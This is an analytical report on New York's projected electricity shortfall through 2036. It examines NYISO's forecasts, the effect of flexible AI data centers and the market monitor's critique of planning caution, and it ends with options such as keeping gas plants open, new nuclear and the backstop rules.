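Potomac Economics (2025), NYISO's market monitor, argued that planners should exclude load growth from the shortfall calculation if that growth depends on the grid having spare capacity. If a data center can connect only when there is enough power for it, a forecast that includes the data center but not the power shows a shortage that could never happen.

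That argument is persuasive only if someone can make the data center wait. NYISO doesn't approve projects, and a developer with its local upgrades in place can start using power even when the state as a whole is short of power. The argument is strongest for projects still years from construction.

### The test with flexible data centers

NYISO estimated that the 2036 need would fall from about 1,850 MW to 850 MW if all the planned data centers cut their demand during peak periods, according to Headwaters Wire. *When data centers use power could shape New York’s grid shortfall* reports the same result and notes that it depends on the cuts happening when the grid needs them.

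Even with flexible data centers, the state would probably have about twice the shortage risk the rules allow. A gap of 850 MW is between the base-case gaps for 2034 and 2035, years for which the model projects 0.18 and 0.29 shortage days. The first shortage could move from 2033 to 2035, though, if the cuts were also worth about 1,000 MW in earlier years. They would then cover the base-case gaps in 2033 and 2034 but not the 1,175 MW gap in 2035.

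The relief is much smaller than the 1,700 MW of new data center demand. Neither article gives the size or length of the cuts, so several explanations for the difference are possible.

The simplest explanation is that NYISO didn't assume the data centers would shut down completely. A 59 percent cut would reduce their demand by 1,000 MW. Some equipment has to stay on to keep data safe and machines cool, and some customers would not accept an interruption.

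A time limit would also reduce the relief, because a data center might agree to stop for only a few hours, while perfect capacity is available in every hour of the year. A shortage that lasted longer would return when the data center started up again. By 2036, winter accounts for about 40 percent of the risk, so cuts made only on summer afternoons would leave much of the problem unsolved.

Location also explains some of the difference, because most of the data centers would be upstate, where extra power would do less to close the 2036 gap. Filling the 1,850 MW gap from the central zone around Syracuse would take 2,200 MW, so each megawatt there would close about 0.84 MW of it. At that rate, cutting all 1,700 MW of data center demand would close about 1,430 MW. In the far west and far north, no amount of new capacity would fill the gap, and each megawatt would help even less as the transmission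 lines filled up.

New York would probably still be short of power in 2036 without any new data centers, but by much less. Not building them would help at least as much as cutting their demand at peak, as in the scenario, so the gap would be 850 MW or less. If each megawatt of avoided demand reduced the gap by a full megawatt, the gap would be 150 MW.

Removing the factories too might eliminate the gap. The state would still be about 260 MW short if removing them gave the same relief per megawatt as the flexible data centers, but it would have 850 MW to spare if each of the 2,700 MW reduced the gap by a full megawatt.

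### The other scenarios

The flexible data center case is one of several ways to vary the forecast. Before the assessment began, NYISO proposed a range for each major assumption. The table arranges its proposals by their likely effect on the grid.

| Assumption | Easier for the grid | Base case | Harder for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Parts of the lower forecast | Baseline forecast | Parts of the higher forecast |
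| New supply | More projects, including some that meet only part of the inclusion rules | Projects that meet the rules | Delays to projects |
| Old plants | No retirements | Standard aging model | More aggressive aging model |
| Power lines | No change | Planned lines on time | Delays to planned lines |

NYISO also proposed varying its assumption about how far the state carries out its energy policies. This could make the forecast shortfall larger or smaller, because the same policies that encourage clean power plants can also encourage electric heating, which increases demand.

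A case in which old plants stay in service would be the most useful comparison with the data center test. The only published result for 2036 is that flexible data centers would reduce the shortfall to 850 MW, but the July figures allow a rough estimate of what the 2,600 MW of old plants would contribute if they didn't retire. Potomac Economics found that New York's older units were out of service for 2,285 hours in 2025, about 26 percent of the year. If the plants were no more reliable than that at peak demand, they would supply about 1,920 MW, just enough to close the gap.

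The old plants would probably do somewhat better, because owners try to schedule maintenance for quieter months. On this estimate, keeping them would help considerably more than making the data centers flexible. The comparison isn't quite fair to data centers, because it assumes that all the plant retirements are avoided but data center demand is only partly cut. It also assumes that owners would pay to keep plants running for more than 70 years.

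In a harsher case, an extra 1,400 MW of large loads, roughly what NYISO's higher scenarios had in 2025, would widen the 2036 gap to between 2,700 and 3,250 MW. The lower figure uses the relief rate from the flexible data center test, and the higher one assumes each extra megawatt adds a full megawatt to the gap. Flexible data centers would be more valuable in that case because there would be more load to cut.

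### How a data center can cut its demand

A data center can use less grid power by computing less or by getting power elsewhere. Both approaches have limits that matter on a hot evening or a cold morning.

Training an AI model is often the easiest work to interrupt. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, so the operator can pause the job and resume it later. Pausing leaves equipment idle and delays the job. Operators can also save power without stopping the job by slowing the chips down.

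Answering users' requests is harder to postpone. Someone who asks a chatbot a question or uses an AI system to write software expects a response within seconds or minutes. The company can give some customers slower service or a smaller model, but its contracts may limit how far it can go. As more people use AI, this work could take up more of the equipment in New York, and a site that could pause easily in its first year might find it much harder four years later.

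A company with several sites can move some of its work to another site if that site has spare chips, the right software and data already in place, and a grid with power to spare. Moving work from Buffalo to Virginia during a heat wave that covers the whole East Coast could just shift the problem to PJM, the grid that serves Virginia. New York may be asking PJM for emergency imports that same evening.

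Batteries let the computers keep running during a shortage. Most data centers already have some, but these usually last only minutes, long enough for backup generators to start. Carrying a data center through a shortage would take a much larger battery. For example, a battery that could supply a 200 MW site for four hours would store 800 megawatt-hours. Spread over 15 hours, that would provide 53 MW, about 27 percent of the site's demand.

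Backup generators can run as long as they have fuel, and large data centers commonly have enough generators to power the whole site. But most burn diesel, and air-quality rules restrict their use. New York defines an emergency generator as one that runs only when the usual power supply is unavailable, for no more than 500 hours a year. An owner who wanted to run generators before the usual supply failed, to help prevent a shortage, would generally need a different permit and might have to install pollution controls. A federal provision had let emergency engines run for up to 100 hours a year to help the grid in an emergency, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2015.

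Diesel is also an unreliable way to reduce New York's winter risk. Data centers would need deliveries on the same icy roads as power plants that switch from gas to oil. *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency* (2026) reported that NYISO was concerned in October about below-normal East Coast stocks of distillate fuel, which includes diesel. Most of the gas-fired capacity that NYISO expects to lose at the winter peak is in eastern New York, so power plants there could compete for that fuel.

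### AI computing and cryptocurrency mining

Much of the evidence that computing can be flexible comes from cryptocurrency mines, which differ from AI data centers in ways that affect flexibility. A bitcoin mine makes many independent guesses and has no users waiting for a result, so it can stop at any time.

Bitcoin miners can profit from shutting down their machines. In August 2023, during a long heat wave in Texas, the mining company Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in credits for using less power. That was more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

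An AI company loses more than a cryptocurrency miner when it cuts its power use. Its chips cost far more per megawatt and lose value quickly as newer ones arrive. Large training jobs also run on thousands of chips working in sync, so stopping some can hold up the rest. NYISO's 1,700 MW would therefore be easier to cut if much of it were mining.

### Evidence from real data centers

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo et al., 2025) describes the best-documented trial with AI equipment, which took place in Phoenix, Arizona, in May 2025. Software from the company Emerald AI controlled a cluster of 256 AI chips in a commercial data center.

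The researchers gave the cluster a mix of typical AI jobs and labeled each one by how much delay its users could tolerate. When demand on the local grid peaked, the software slowed or paused the more flexible jobs and protected the others. It cut the cluster's power use by 25 percent for three hours without batteries or generators, while keeping the jobs within their agreed performance limits.

This is good evidence that software can control AI work in response to the grid, but weaker evidence on whether New York could rely on the same method. A cluster of 256 chips uses well under a megawatt, while the average request in New York's queue is for more than 260 MW. The researchers also chose the mix of jobs, and a commercial operator whose customers all wanted immediate answers would have had less work to pause.

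If all 1,700 MW of new data centers in New York cut their demand by 25 percent, demand would fall by 425 MW. That would more than close the 2033 gap but leave a gap of more than 1,400 MW in 2036. To provide the 1,000 MW of relief in NYISO's scenario, data centers would have to cut their demand by at least 59 percent, more than twice as much as in Phoenix.

Google reported in 2025 that it had worked with the Omaha utility to reduce the power its data centers used for machine learning during three grid events in Nebraska the year before. It then signed agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to do the same in their areas. A contract with a utility is better evidence of willingness to cut power than a laboratory trial. Google has unusual advantages, though, because it runs its own software and has data centers in many regions.

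In July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia caused dips in voltage, and data centers using about 1,500 MW switched to their backup supplies almost at once. Grid operators had not asked for the cut and had to act to keep the voltage from rising too high. The incident showed that data centers can leave the grid quickly and at the scale New York would need. Doing this safely would require grid operators to decide when the cuts happen and to bring the demand back gradually.

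### The Duke University estimate

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., 2025), a Duke University study, examined hourly demand in 22 areas that together cover about 95 percent of the US peak. It estimated how much constant new demand each area could add without exceeding its past seasonal peaks if the new customers cut their use in the busiest hours.

The national grid could take on an estimated 76,000 MW of new demand, about 10 percent of the national peak, if the new customers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity. If they gave up 1 percent, it could take on 126,000 MW. At 0.25 percent, the customers would have to cut their use in about 85 hours a year, for an average of 1.7 hours at a time. At least half of the new demand could keep running in almost 90 percent of those hours.

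The reasoning behind these numbers is that a power system built for a few extreme hours has spare capacity for the rest of the year, so a customer who avoids those hours can use existing equipment. In slides on large loads, ESIG (2026), the association of grid specialists, gives the example of a flexible customer that adds to demand for most of the year without raising the peak.

Norris and colleagues presented their result as a first estimate and left out several things that planners have to consider. They did not model the limits of power lines within each area. They also treated supply that had met a past peak as available in other hours, but owners use the quieter months to repair their plants. Filling those months with new demand would leave less time for maintenance, and many of New York's older units already have little time for it.

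A larger problem is that the study's method assumes the grid can still meet its old peaks, while NYISO's base case expects some of the plants that met those peaks to be gone by 2036. Flexible data centers avoid adding to the peak, but they can't replace the power lost when an old plant in Queens closes. In NYISO's scenario, New York is still 850 MW short after the data centers cut their demand.

The study is therefore better evidence about how much supply new demand requires than about the whole shortfall. It supports the view that New York could connect many data centers without building a full megawatt of new supply for each megawatt they use, provided they actually cut back.

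### How long and how often

A three-hour cut in data centers' power use would help with the statewide gap, since it would last through most of the shortage on an average shortage day in 2036. But the worst shortages in the Reliability Council's simulation lasted 11 hours, and a data center that started drawing power again after three hours would make the rest of such a shortage worse.

New York City's forecast deficit is much longer, at 15 consecutive hours in summer 2036. The Phoenix trial covered three hours. Pausing some training for 15 hours is technically possible, but the machines would lose most of a day's work, and batteries sized for a short evening peak would run out long before the deficit ended.

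Cuts at upstate data centers would not shrink that deficit anyway, and few large data centers are likely to open in the city itself.

How often data centers would have to cut their power use depends on where those cuts come in the order of emergency steps. In the model, operators take at least one emergency step on about 21.5 days in 2036. If data centers had to cut first, they could face interruptions on all of those days. If operators turned to them only after using every other step, data centers would face cuts on an average of 0.6 days a year, totaling about two hours.

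ESIG's slides include an imagined conversation in which a data center refuses to be flexible, then reconsiders when the utility offers to connect it three years sooner with a better long-term contract. For a company racing to open new computing capacity, connecting three years earlier could be worth far more than the two hours a year it would lose.

Capacity prices could also give data centers an incentive to leave equipment idle at times. Potomac Economics estimated that in New York City, a 743 MW increase in the market's requirement would change prices by about $150,000 per megawatt a year. If a megawatt of AI equipment costs $30 million and lasts five years, leaving it idle for 100 hours would waste about $68,000 of its value. A payment of $150,000 would cover that loss, though not necessarily the lost business. Prices are likely to be lower upstate, where most of the projects are.

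Planners can't count on data centers to cut their power use just because they have an incentive to. They also need to know how many megawatts will drop, how quickly, for how long, and what happens to an operator that fails to comply. A company might agree to the terms in 2030 and find by 2036 that its customers no longer accept interruptions. NASUCA (2026), the national association of state utility consumer advocates, describes federal orders that now require grid operators to develop services for large loads that agree to limit their use. Until particular data centers make such commitments, NYISO has good reason to keep the 1,000 MW of relief in a scenario rather than its base case.

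## How reliable the forecast is

NYISO's previous forecast of a shortage changed several times in under two years, which gives some idea of how much the 225 MW and 1,850 MW figures could still change.

### The 2024 forecast and its revisions

In 2024, NYISO's preliminary results showed a statewide shortfall of about 1,000 MW by 2034. Market participants disputed how planners had treated large power users, because some of them can stop using power when the grid is strained. In the final assessment, NYISO assumed that cryptocurrency mines and hydrogen plants would do so at peak times. That assumption eliminated the shortfall without any new power plants.

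New York City would still be short 17 MW for one hour on the peak day of 2033 and 97 MW for three hours in 2034, according to the October 2025 draft of NYISO's *2025-2034 Comprehensive Reliability Plan* (2025). The larger shortfall is less than 1 percent of the city's forecast 2034 peak of 11,390 MW.

In 2025, NYISO lowered the city's demand forecast by about 200 MW for every year. The 220 MW cut for 2034 turned the 97 MW shortfall into a surplus of about 120 MW. That May, NYISO told market participants that it would not seek solutions because the need no longer existed.

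The city's outlook soon worsened again. In October 2025, the planned closure of the Gowanus and Narrows barges produced a new shortfall starting in 2026. By April 2026, NYISO's tables also showed the city 176 MW short in 2034, even with every planned project running. One likely reason is that planners had lowered their estimate of existing plants' summer output by 310 MW, a change that Patton and colleagues discussed in their 2025 memo. If most of that loss was in the city, it would explain nearly all of the reversal. The November 2026 assessment restored the need that NYISO had dropped in May 2025, with a larger shortfall starting a year earlier.

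A revision of about 2 percent in forecast demand was enough to remove a declared need. Cutting the forecast statewide peak by 2 percent, or about 640 MW, would turn the 2033 shortfall into a surplus of roughly 400 MW, and raising it by the same amount would nearly quadruple the shortfall. Changes on this scale are common. NYISO's near-term statewide forecast rose by roughly 370 MW between fall 2025 and the 2026 Gold Book, mostly because of one zone in the far north.

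### Five estimates for 2034

The year 2034 appears in all of NYISO's recent long-range studies, so the estimates for it are easy to compare.

| Estimate | Statewide result for 2034 |
|---|---|
| 2024 assessment, preliminary | about 1,000 MW short |
| 2024 assessment, final | meets the standard, with almost no surplus |
| 2025 plan, baseline | 0.052 shortage days, about half the limit |
| 2025 plan, with the aging model | 0.415 shortage days, about four times the limit |
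| 2026 assessment, preliminary | 0.182 shortage days, 725 MW short |

NYISO declared no need in its 2025 plan because the baseline was the plan's official result. Its board approved the plan on November 18, 2025, according to *NYISO Reliability Plan*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Exactly a year later, NYISO announced the first statewide deficiency.

The 2026 result is worse than the 2025 baseline but better than the 2025 result with the aging model, because planners had made several assumptions less severe since 2025. The aging model removed about 3,000 MW by 2034 in the 2025 plan, but removes about 2,600 MW by 2036 in the 2026 version. Planners now assume that 5,400 MW of gas capacity will have no fuel at the winter peak, down from 6,400 MW, and they count on 6,200 MW of new projects, up from 4,400 MW. But they became stricter about emergency imports and flexible customers.

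On this record, an error of 1,000 MW in a forecast made eight to ten years ahead would not be surprising. The 225 MW shortfall forecast for 2033 is well within that range, so the first year of shortage could easily change. The 1,850 MW shortfall forecast for 2036 is outside it, but a few favorable changes together could still erase it. All the estimates show a thin margin by 2034, and even the more favorable ones leave little room for a late project or an unexpected closure.

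### Why the market monitor thinks NYISO is too cautious

Potomac Economics, the market monitor, reports directly to NYISO's board and has made the most detailed case against NYISO's caution. In the 2025 memo, Patton and colleagues argued that customers could end up paying for capacity they don't need. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. NYISO sets one capacity requirement for the market that pays plants to be available and, in effect, another in its planning studies. For New York City in 2025–2026, the planning requirement was 743 MW higher, mostly because planners used a higher demand forecast and assumed more breakdowns.
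2. The market can then show a surplus when planners see almost none. In summer 2025 the city had 620 MW more than the market required, but only 50 to 230 MW to spare in a planning study.
3. A surplus keeps capacity prices low, so investors have little reason to meet a need that only the planners see. They have even less reason if the need rests on a scenario they find improbable.
4. NYISO has to arrange a solution outside the market, such as a contract that keeps an old plant open. The extra supply adds to the surplus and pushes prices down further.
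5. Other owners earn less, so they spend less on maintenance and close more plants. NYISO then needs more contracts, and customers pay more over the long term.

The memo doesn't estimate the total cost of basing the market on assumptions as cautious as those in the planning studies. A rough upper estimate is about $1.3 billion a year, if closing the 743 MW gap raised the city's capacity prices by about $150,000 per megawatt a year and all of the city's roughly 8,600 MW of plants earned the increase.

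Patton, LeeVanSchaick and Coscia (2025), in *MMU Comments on the 2025 Q3 Short Term Assessment of Reliability (STAR)*, already expected NYISO to keep up to 1,130 MW in New York City and 254 MW on Long Island through out-of-market contracts like those in step four.

Part of the gap in step one may come from the capacity market's outage rates. The monitor itself thinks they are too low, and correcting them would raise the market requirement toward the planners' figure.

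The argument also assumes that higher prices will bring in more supply. Higher prices can lead an owner to repair an old plant, but they are less likely to produce a new gas plant in New York, which denied air permits to Danskammer's proposed replacement. Patton and colleagues recognize the problem and want fewer barriers to connecting, siting and permitting new plants. While those barriers remain, the market will respond to a shortage more slowly than it would in theory.

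NYISO has since addressed some of the criticism. The 2026 base case uses the baseline demand forecast and outage rates from New York's own zones, so the two main causes of the 743 MW gap should matter less. NYISO also still declares needs using a single base case, rather than the wider "range of plausible futures" that it recommended in its 2025 plan and the monitor opposed. But the base case now includes the aging model that the monitor criticized, which accounts for a large share of the forecast loss of supply. According to Potomac Economics' *New York ISO*, the monitor published further comments on the planning process in May 2026, two months before NYISO presented its preliminary results.

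### How much reliability is worth

NYISO and the monitor also disagree about the reliability standard. NYISO wants planners to examine whether the grid can manage without emergency measures. Patton and colleagues advised NYISO not to pursue such a stricter standard. Using reserves or emergency imports doesn't cut off anyone's power, and they think spending heavily to avoid these measures would place an unreasonably high value on reliability.

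Meeting the existing standard is already expensive for the amount of lost power it prevents. If perfect capacity cost $150,000 per megawatt a year, filling the 1,850 MW gap would cost about $280 million a year. In the preliminary results, customers would lose an average of 1,823 megawatt-hours in 2036 if nobody filled the gap. The new capacity would therefore cost more than $150,000 for each megawatt-hour of lost power it prevented, while households normally pay a few hundred dollars for a megawatt-hour.

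The standard may still be right, because power cuts in extreme heat or cold can kill people and the same capacity would also make emergency measures less frequent. The calculation also assumes the base case is accurate, and the strongest argument for caution is that the base case may be too optimistic.

### Environmental objections

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, criticized the 2025 plan's methods and its recommendation for more natural gas on the day NYISO released the plan, Utility Dive (2025) reported. An environmental group had disputed NYISO's analysis before, according to Post Journal (2025).

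People can object to gas even if the forecast is right. If New York is 1,850 MW short, it could still fill the gap with batteries, efficiency or flexible customers. In its plan, NYISO called for several thousand megawatts of new "dispatchable" generation, meaning plants that operators can turn on when needed. It also said the state's climate targets would require emissions-free plants able to run in any weather. For the next ten years, though, gas is the most familiar way to provide dispatchable supply, so environmental groups understandably read the plan as an argument for gas.

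NYISO tested how much clean projects already in development could reduce the risk. With the aging model included, adding about 7,900 MW of solar, wind and storage cut the 2034 risk from 0.415 to 0.152 shortage days, still above the limit of 0.1. Meeting the limit would have required roughly another 400 MW of perfect capacity.

Most of the benefit at peak times probably comes from the batteries. In a separate calculation of supply at the peak, the projects' 4,219 MW of solar counts for only 506 MW in summer and nothing in winter, while the 2,519 MW of batteries count in full if they have enough charge. The test gives environmental groups good evidence that clean supply can cover much of the shortfall. It also suggests that the state would need more clean supply than developers were close to building in 2025, or would have to reduce demand as well.

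For household customers, the main worry about excessive caution is higher bills, a concern the monitor's memo sets out in the most detail. They also have a lot to lose if NYISO is not cautious enough, because they could be left without power.

### The case for caution

The Regional Plan Association, which owns no power plants and supports more renewable power, calls NYISO's forecasts conservative but thinks they need to be. One reason is how long it takes to add supply. Con Edison's proposed cable into New York City could not enter service before 2035, and the replacement barges at Gowanus could not start before mid-2031. A large data center can open sooner than either. If NYISO waited until 2030 to be more certain about 2033, the state would have few options beyond keeping old plants open and asking customers to use less.

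The consequences of a wrong forecast are also uneven. NYISO calculated the expected number of shortage days in 2034 under its three demand forecasts, with and without the aging model.

| Demand forecast | Without the aging model | With the aging model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| Baseline | 0.052 | 0.415 |
| Higher | 2.469 | 7.866 |

In this test, the choice of demand forecast matters more than the aging model. The state passes easily with lower demand even if old plants close at the modeled rate, and it fails badly with higher demand even if they all stay open.

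The table also shows that a single forecast can understate the risk, because unexpectedly high demand can multiply the risk many times, while unexpectedly low demand can only reduce it to zero. Suppose the lower and higher forecasts each have a 25 percent chance of coming true and the baseline has a 50 percent chance. With the aging model included, the average risk is then about 2.2 days, more than five times the baseline result. Even if the lower and higher forecasts each had only a 5 percent chance, the average would be nearly double the baseline.

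The monitor argues that the worst cases tend to correct themselves. Rising prices would slow data center construction or lead more data centers to bring their own power, and regulators could slow the shift to electric heating. New York would also see demand rising for several years before it faced eight shortage days in a summer and winter. That makes the figure of 7.866 days unlikely, but part of the correction would come from canceled projects and higher bills.

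The events of June 24, 2025, support NYISO's case. Demand that day would have reached about 32,850 MW if customers in emergency programs had not cut back, nearly 1,400 MW above the forecast for a typical summer. About 7,000 MW of capacity was unavailable, and neighboring grids cut New York's imports by about 2,000 MW. NYISO bought 1,960 MW of emergency power and declared a major emergency that lasted a little over an hour and a half. The simulations already allow for hot summers and breakdowns, but that evening makes it harder to argue that planners worry too much about several problems happening at once.

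### What the 10,000 MW figure means

The widest range in the 2025 plan runs from a surplus of 2,800 MW in 2034 to a shortfall of about 10,300 MW. These figures are for the statewide system margin, which is the supply left over at peak demand when operators keep their ten-minute reserves and use no emergency measures. They aren't comparable with the 225 MW and 1,850 MW figures, which come from a different calculation.

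| Scenario for 2034 | Summer margin (MW) | Winter margin (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 7,900 MW of extra clean projects, with batteries at full output | +2,800 | +600 |
| The same projects, with batteries supplying nothing | +100 | −2,100 |
| Lower demand forecast | +2,500 | +800 |
| Baseline | −500 | −2,300 |
| Baseline with the aging model | −2,900 | −4,100 |
| Higher demand forecast with the aging model | −6,100 | −10,000 |
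| Every large load in the queue connects | −8,600 | −10,300 |

The baseline is 2,300 MW short in winter by this measure, yet its risk is about half of what the reliability standard allows. A headline that New York could be "10,000 MW short" would therefore greatly exaggerate how much new capacity the rules require.

The two worst cases are also extreme. One assumes every large load in the queue opens on time and uses all the power it requested, which would add more than 8,000 MW to the baseline. In its 2026 base case, NYISO expects demand equal to only about a fifth of the queue. The other case combines the aging model with rapid growth in large loads, electric heating and electric vehicles, and assumes the state makes little use of managed charging.

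NYISO concluded that most plausible futures point to significant shortfalls within ten years. Of the 12 cases it compared, including the baseline, nine have a negative margin in summer and ten in winter. But NYISO chose the cases and gave them no probabilities, so these counts don't show how likely a shortfall is. The cases are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. For example, the result changes by 2,700 MW depending on whether the extra batteries can supply power at the peak.

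### The power producers' view

Plant owners largely agree with NYISO. The Independent Power Producers of New York (IPPNY, 2025) called the 2025 plan's findings "honest and robust" and warned of an extremely narrow margin for error. After the local shortfalls of October 2025, IPPNY blamed the planned closure of peaking plants under state policy and weak incentives to invest. It also backed repowering, or replacing the equipment at old plants with newer generators.

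Power producers would benefit from higher capacity prices and easier permits, so their support is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Their complaint that the market gives plant owners too little reason to invest is more interesting, because the market monitor shares it. The monitor partly blames planning decisions that create surpluses, while the producers put more of the blame on state policy.

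### What to watch

Much of the evidence will arrive before 2033. The import and new-supply figures below are from NYISO's preliminary results.

- New large loads: the base case has 2,700 MW by 2036. If the total heads toward 4,100 MW, the 2036 need could grow by 850 to 1,400 MW. If it heads toward 1,300 MW, the need could shrink by a similar amount.
- Flexible data centers: enforceable agreements to cut demand at peak could reduce the 2036 need by about 1,000 MW. General promises to be flexible would not.
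- Old plants: the base case loses about 2,600 MW to aging by 2036, and none of it before 2032. Unplanned closures before then would bring the shortage forward. If all the plants stayed open and ran about as reliably as they do now, the 2036 need could fall by roughly 1,900 MW.
- State-owned gas plants: the base case closes 517 MW after 2030. In a test for the 2025 plan, keeping these plants open reduced the 2034 need by about 225 MW. They had no effect on the winter risk, so they would help more in 2033 than in 2036.
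- New solar, wind and storage: the base case counts on about 6,200 MW, of which at least 1,600 MW had probably not started construction by mid-2026. Cancellations would raise the need, and additional batteries would lower it.
- Nuclear licenses: New York's four nuclear units have more than 3,500 MW of capacity, and three of their licenses expire before 2035. NYISO's 2025 baseline kept all four running. Losing even one could add hundreds of megawatts to the need.
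- Emergency imports: the assumed limit falls to 2,500 MW by 2036. The need would grow if neighboring grids could spare less than that, and shrink if the limit stayed near the 3,500 MW that NYISO assumed in 2024.
- New York City's demand forecast: the city is about 400 MW short in 2032. A cut of 400 MW in its forecast peak would remove that year's deficit, but a cut like the one in 2025 would only halve it.

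## How New York can close the gap

When NYISO declares a need, it invites companies to propose ways to meet it. If too few do, it can require a local utility to build something. This fallback suits the shortfalls in New York City and the Lower Hudson Valley better than the statewide one, because utilities only have to offer power lines, and lines within New York can't fix a statewide shortage of supply.

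### The steps after the assessment

Headwaters Wire gave the order of the next steps. The details below come from the tariff, NYISO's federally approved rulebook, as it appears in *New York Comprehensive System Planning Process* (2026), a February working draft from NYISO that also contains proposed changes.

1. Two committees of market participants vote on the draft assessment before it goes to NYISO's board. The market monitor also reviews it, to see whether a flaw in the market rules needs fixing. If the board wants changes, it must consider one committee's comments before making a final decision.
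2. NYISO asks for updates to the base case. In the last cycle this step removed the only declared need.
3. If needs remain, NYISO asks for solutions. Power plants, power lines and cuts in demand can all compete.
4. Developers have 60 days to respond. Con Edison and the other utilities that NYISO named must submit backstop proposals in the same period.
5. NYISO checks whether each proposal is viable and sufficient. A viable project is technically practical, has a credible way to get the land it needs and can be ready in time. A sufficient one eliminates the whole need.
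6. NYISO publishes the Comprehensive Reliability Plan for 2027 to 2036, which lists the proposals that passed and states whether a regulated project is necessary.

In the last cycle, NYISO published the assessment in December 2024, updated the base case in May 2025 and finished the plan that November. At the same pace, developers would submit proposals in summer 2027 and NYISO would finish the plan near the end of that year. That would leave about four and a half years before the local shortfalls begin in summer 2032.

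The sufficiency test is hard for small regulated projects to pass. A regulated proposal for 500 MW of batteries would fail it if the need were 1,850 MW, unless the proposal was part of a larger package. NYISO doesn't have to reject a market project for being too small, so several small ones could meet the need together.

### Why the backstop may not work statewide

A utility may include power plants or demand cuts in its backstop proposal, but its obligation to propose and build a solution covers only transmission. To find out whether transmission could help, NYISO runs a simulation with no limits on the lines inside the state. If the state is still short of power, the cause is a lack of supply, as with the shortfall that starts in 2033.

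No company has a clear duty to build what is needed to close the statewide gap. A line to a neighboring grid could count as a backstop, but it would help only if the neighbor had power to send. Otherwise the state depends on market projects, utilities that volunteer to do more than required, or action by state officials.

The backstop is more useful for the two local needs, which new lines can reduce as long as there is power to fill them.

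### Who pays

In a market solution, a developer raises the money and tries to earn it back by selling electricity and capacity. Customers pay through market prices. If the project costs too much or demand never appears, the owner takes the loss. NYISO's *2026 Power Trends* makes this a central argument for markets.

Customers carry much more of the risk under a regulated backstop. A utility can recover the cost of preparing its proposal and seeking approvals, and NYISO's tariff spreads the cost of a selected transmission project among customers. If a $1 billion line ends up costing $1.3 billion, federal regulators decide whether customers pay the extra $300 million.

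NYISO selects only transmission projects for this kind of cost recovery. A regulated battery or power plant would need another source of revenue, most likely through state regulators. This is another reason the backstop process suits the local shortfalls better.

### When NYISO can order a backstop

Each regulated project has a trigger date, the latest date on which NYISO can tell the developer to go ahead and still have the project ready in time. If the need starts in June 2032, a line that takes three years to build has a trigger date of June 2029. A line that takes five years has a trigger date of June 2027, probably before the next plan is finished.

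Under NYISO's *Open Access Transmission Tariff*, NYISO triggers a utility's backstop when three conditions hold:

- The need remains and market projects won't meet it in time.
- The backstop is either the only regulated project that passed the tests or the transmission project that NYISO selected.
- Its trigger date falls within 36 months of the day NYISO presents its evaluation of the proposals.

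If no regulated project has a trigger date in that 36-month window, NYISO selects none in that cycle. Waiting gives market developers more time and avoids committing customers' money too early, which works well for quick projects but poorly for slow ones. Con Edison proposed its new cable into the city in January 2026 and said it could not finish the cable before 2035. For a project with that lead time of about nine years, the trigger date for a 2032 need would have been in 2023, before NYISO had found the need.

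### The options compared

The table covers supply beyond the base case. Sizes are rated capacity unless marked otherwise, and the dates for new gas, batteries and offshore wind are rough estimates.

| Option | Size | Earliest date | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay closing the state-owned gas plants | 517 MW | Already running | A state law requires them to close after 2030 unless an exception applies |
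| Keep the Gowanus and Narrows barges | about 570 MW | Already running | A state pollution rule ends their extension in May 2029 |
| Replace the Gowanus barges | 819 MW | Mid-2031 | No permits or financing |
| Keep other old plants open | up to about 1,900 MW of perfect capacity | Already running | Repair costs and worsening breakdowns |
| Build a new gas plant | about 500 MW each | Early to mid-2030s | State permits and winter fuel |
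| Add batteries | Many projects of different sizes | Before 2033 | They run out in long shortages |
| Build another offshore wind farm | about 800 MW | Mid-2030s | Federal opposition |
| Get more emergency imports | up to 1,000 MW in 2036 | Depends on neighbors | Neighbors may be short of power at the same time |
| Build new nuclear plants | 5,000 MW | Years after 2033 | Construction time, cost and sites |

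Delaying the closure of the state-owned gas plants is the easiest first step, and it might cover most of the first-year shortfall in New York City, the Lower Hudson Valley and the state as a whole. The plants supply about 370 MW in New York City's test, which would cover nearly all of the city's 400 MW shortfall in 2032 and more than cover the Lower Hudson Valley's 130 MW. In the test for NYISO's 2025 plan, keeping them open also reduced the statewide need for 2034 by about 225 MW, the size of the 2033 gap.

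It would help much less in 2036, when the shortfalls are far larger and winter accounts for much of the statewide risk. People who live near the plants would also have to put up with pollution the legislature had promised to end. But the new assessment gives the Power Authority better evidence for using the law's reliability exception.

Keeping other old plants open would give New York more time to close the gap, but NYISO's rules treat contracts to keep plants open as temporary. The base case leaves out any plant that stays open only under such a contract. The barges could prevent outages in a particular summer, but the long-term need would remain.

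### New gas, wind and imports

NYISO expects the state to rely on fossil fuels to keep the grid reliable for at least another 20 years, according to Post Journal's *ISO calls for new generation, transmission upgrades* (2026). Existing plants could supply much of this power, but some may have to come from new ones.

The state's climate law has been one barrier to new gas plants, and it blocked the one proposed at Danskammer. Governor Kathy Hochul weakened the law in 2026 after the state struggled to build large renewable projects, according to Canary Media's *New York’s big new bet on nuclear energy*. That may make a new gas plant easier to permit, but a developer would still need financing, equipment and a way to get fuel in winter.

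Federal actions have delayed offshore wind projects, so planners can't rely on a new one being built on a normal schedule. It would also do little to reduce the city's summer shortfall, because planners count on only about 10 percent of Empire Wind's rated capacity at the summer peak. The Regional Plan Association observed that onshore wind has helped reliability most in winter, when winds are stronger and gas supply is more volatile. NYISO wants more wind and solar, along with long-duration storage.

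NYISO assumes that the Champlain Hudson line from Quebec delivers no power in winter. A second line on the same terms would help in the summer of 2033 but not with the winter risk in 2036. To help in both seasons, it would need a seller that guarantees winter supply.

### The nuclear plan

On the day NYISO released its assessment, Hochul announced a plan for 5,000 MW of new nuclear power. The New York State Energy Research and Development Authority wrote the plan with the Department of Public Service. It contains 30 recommendations based on 12 technical studies, according to Headwaters Wire's *New York completes master plan for 5 gigawatts of new nuclear power* (2026).

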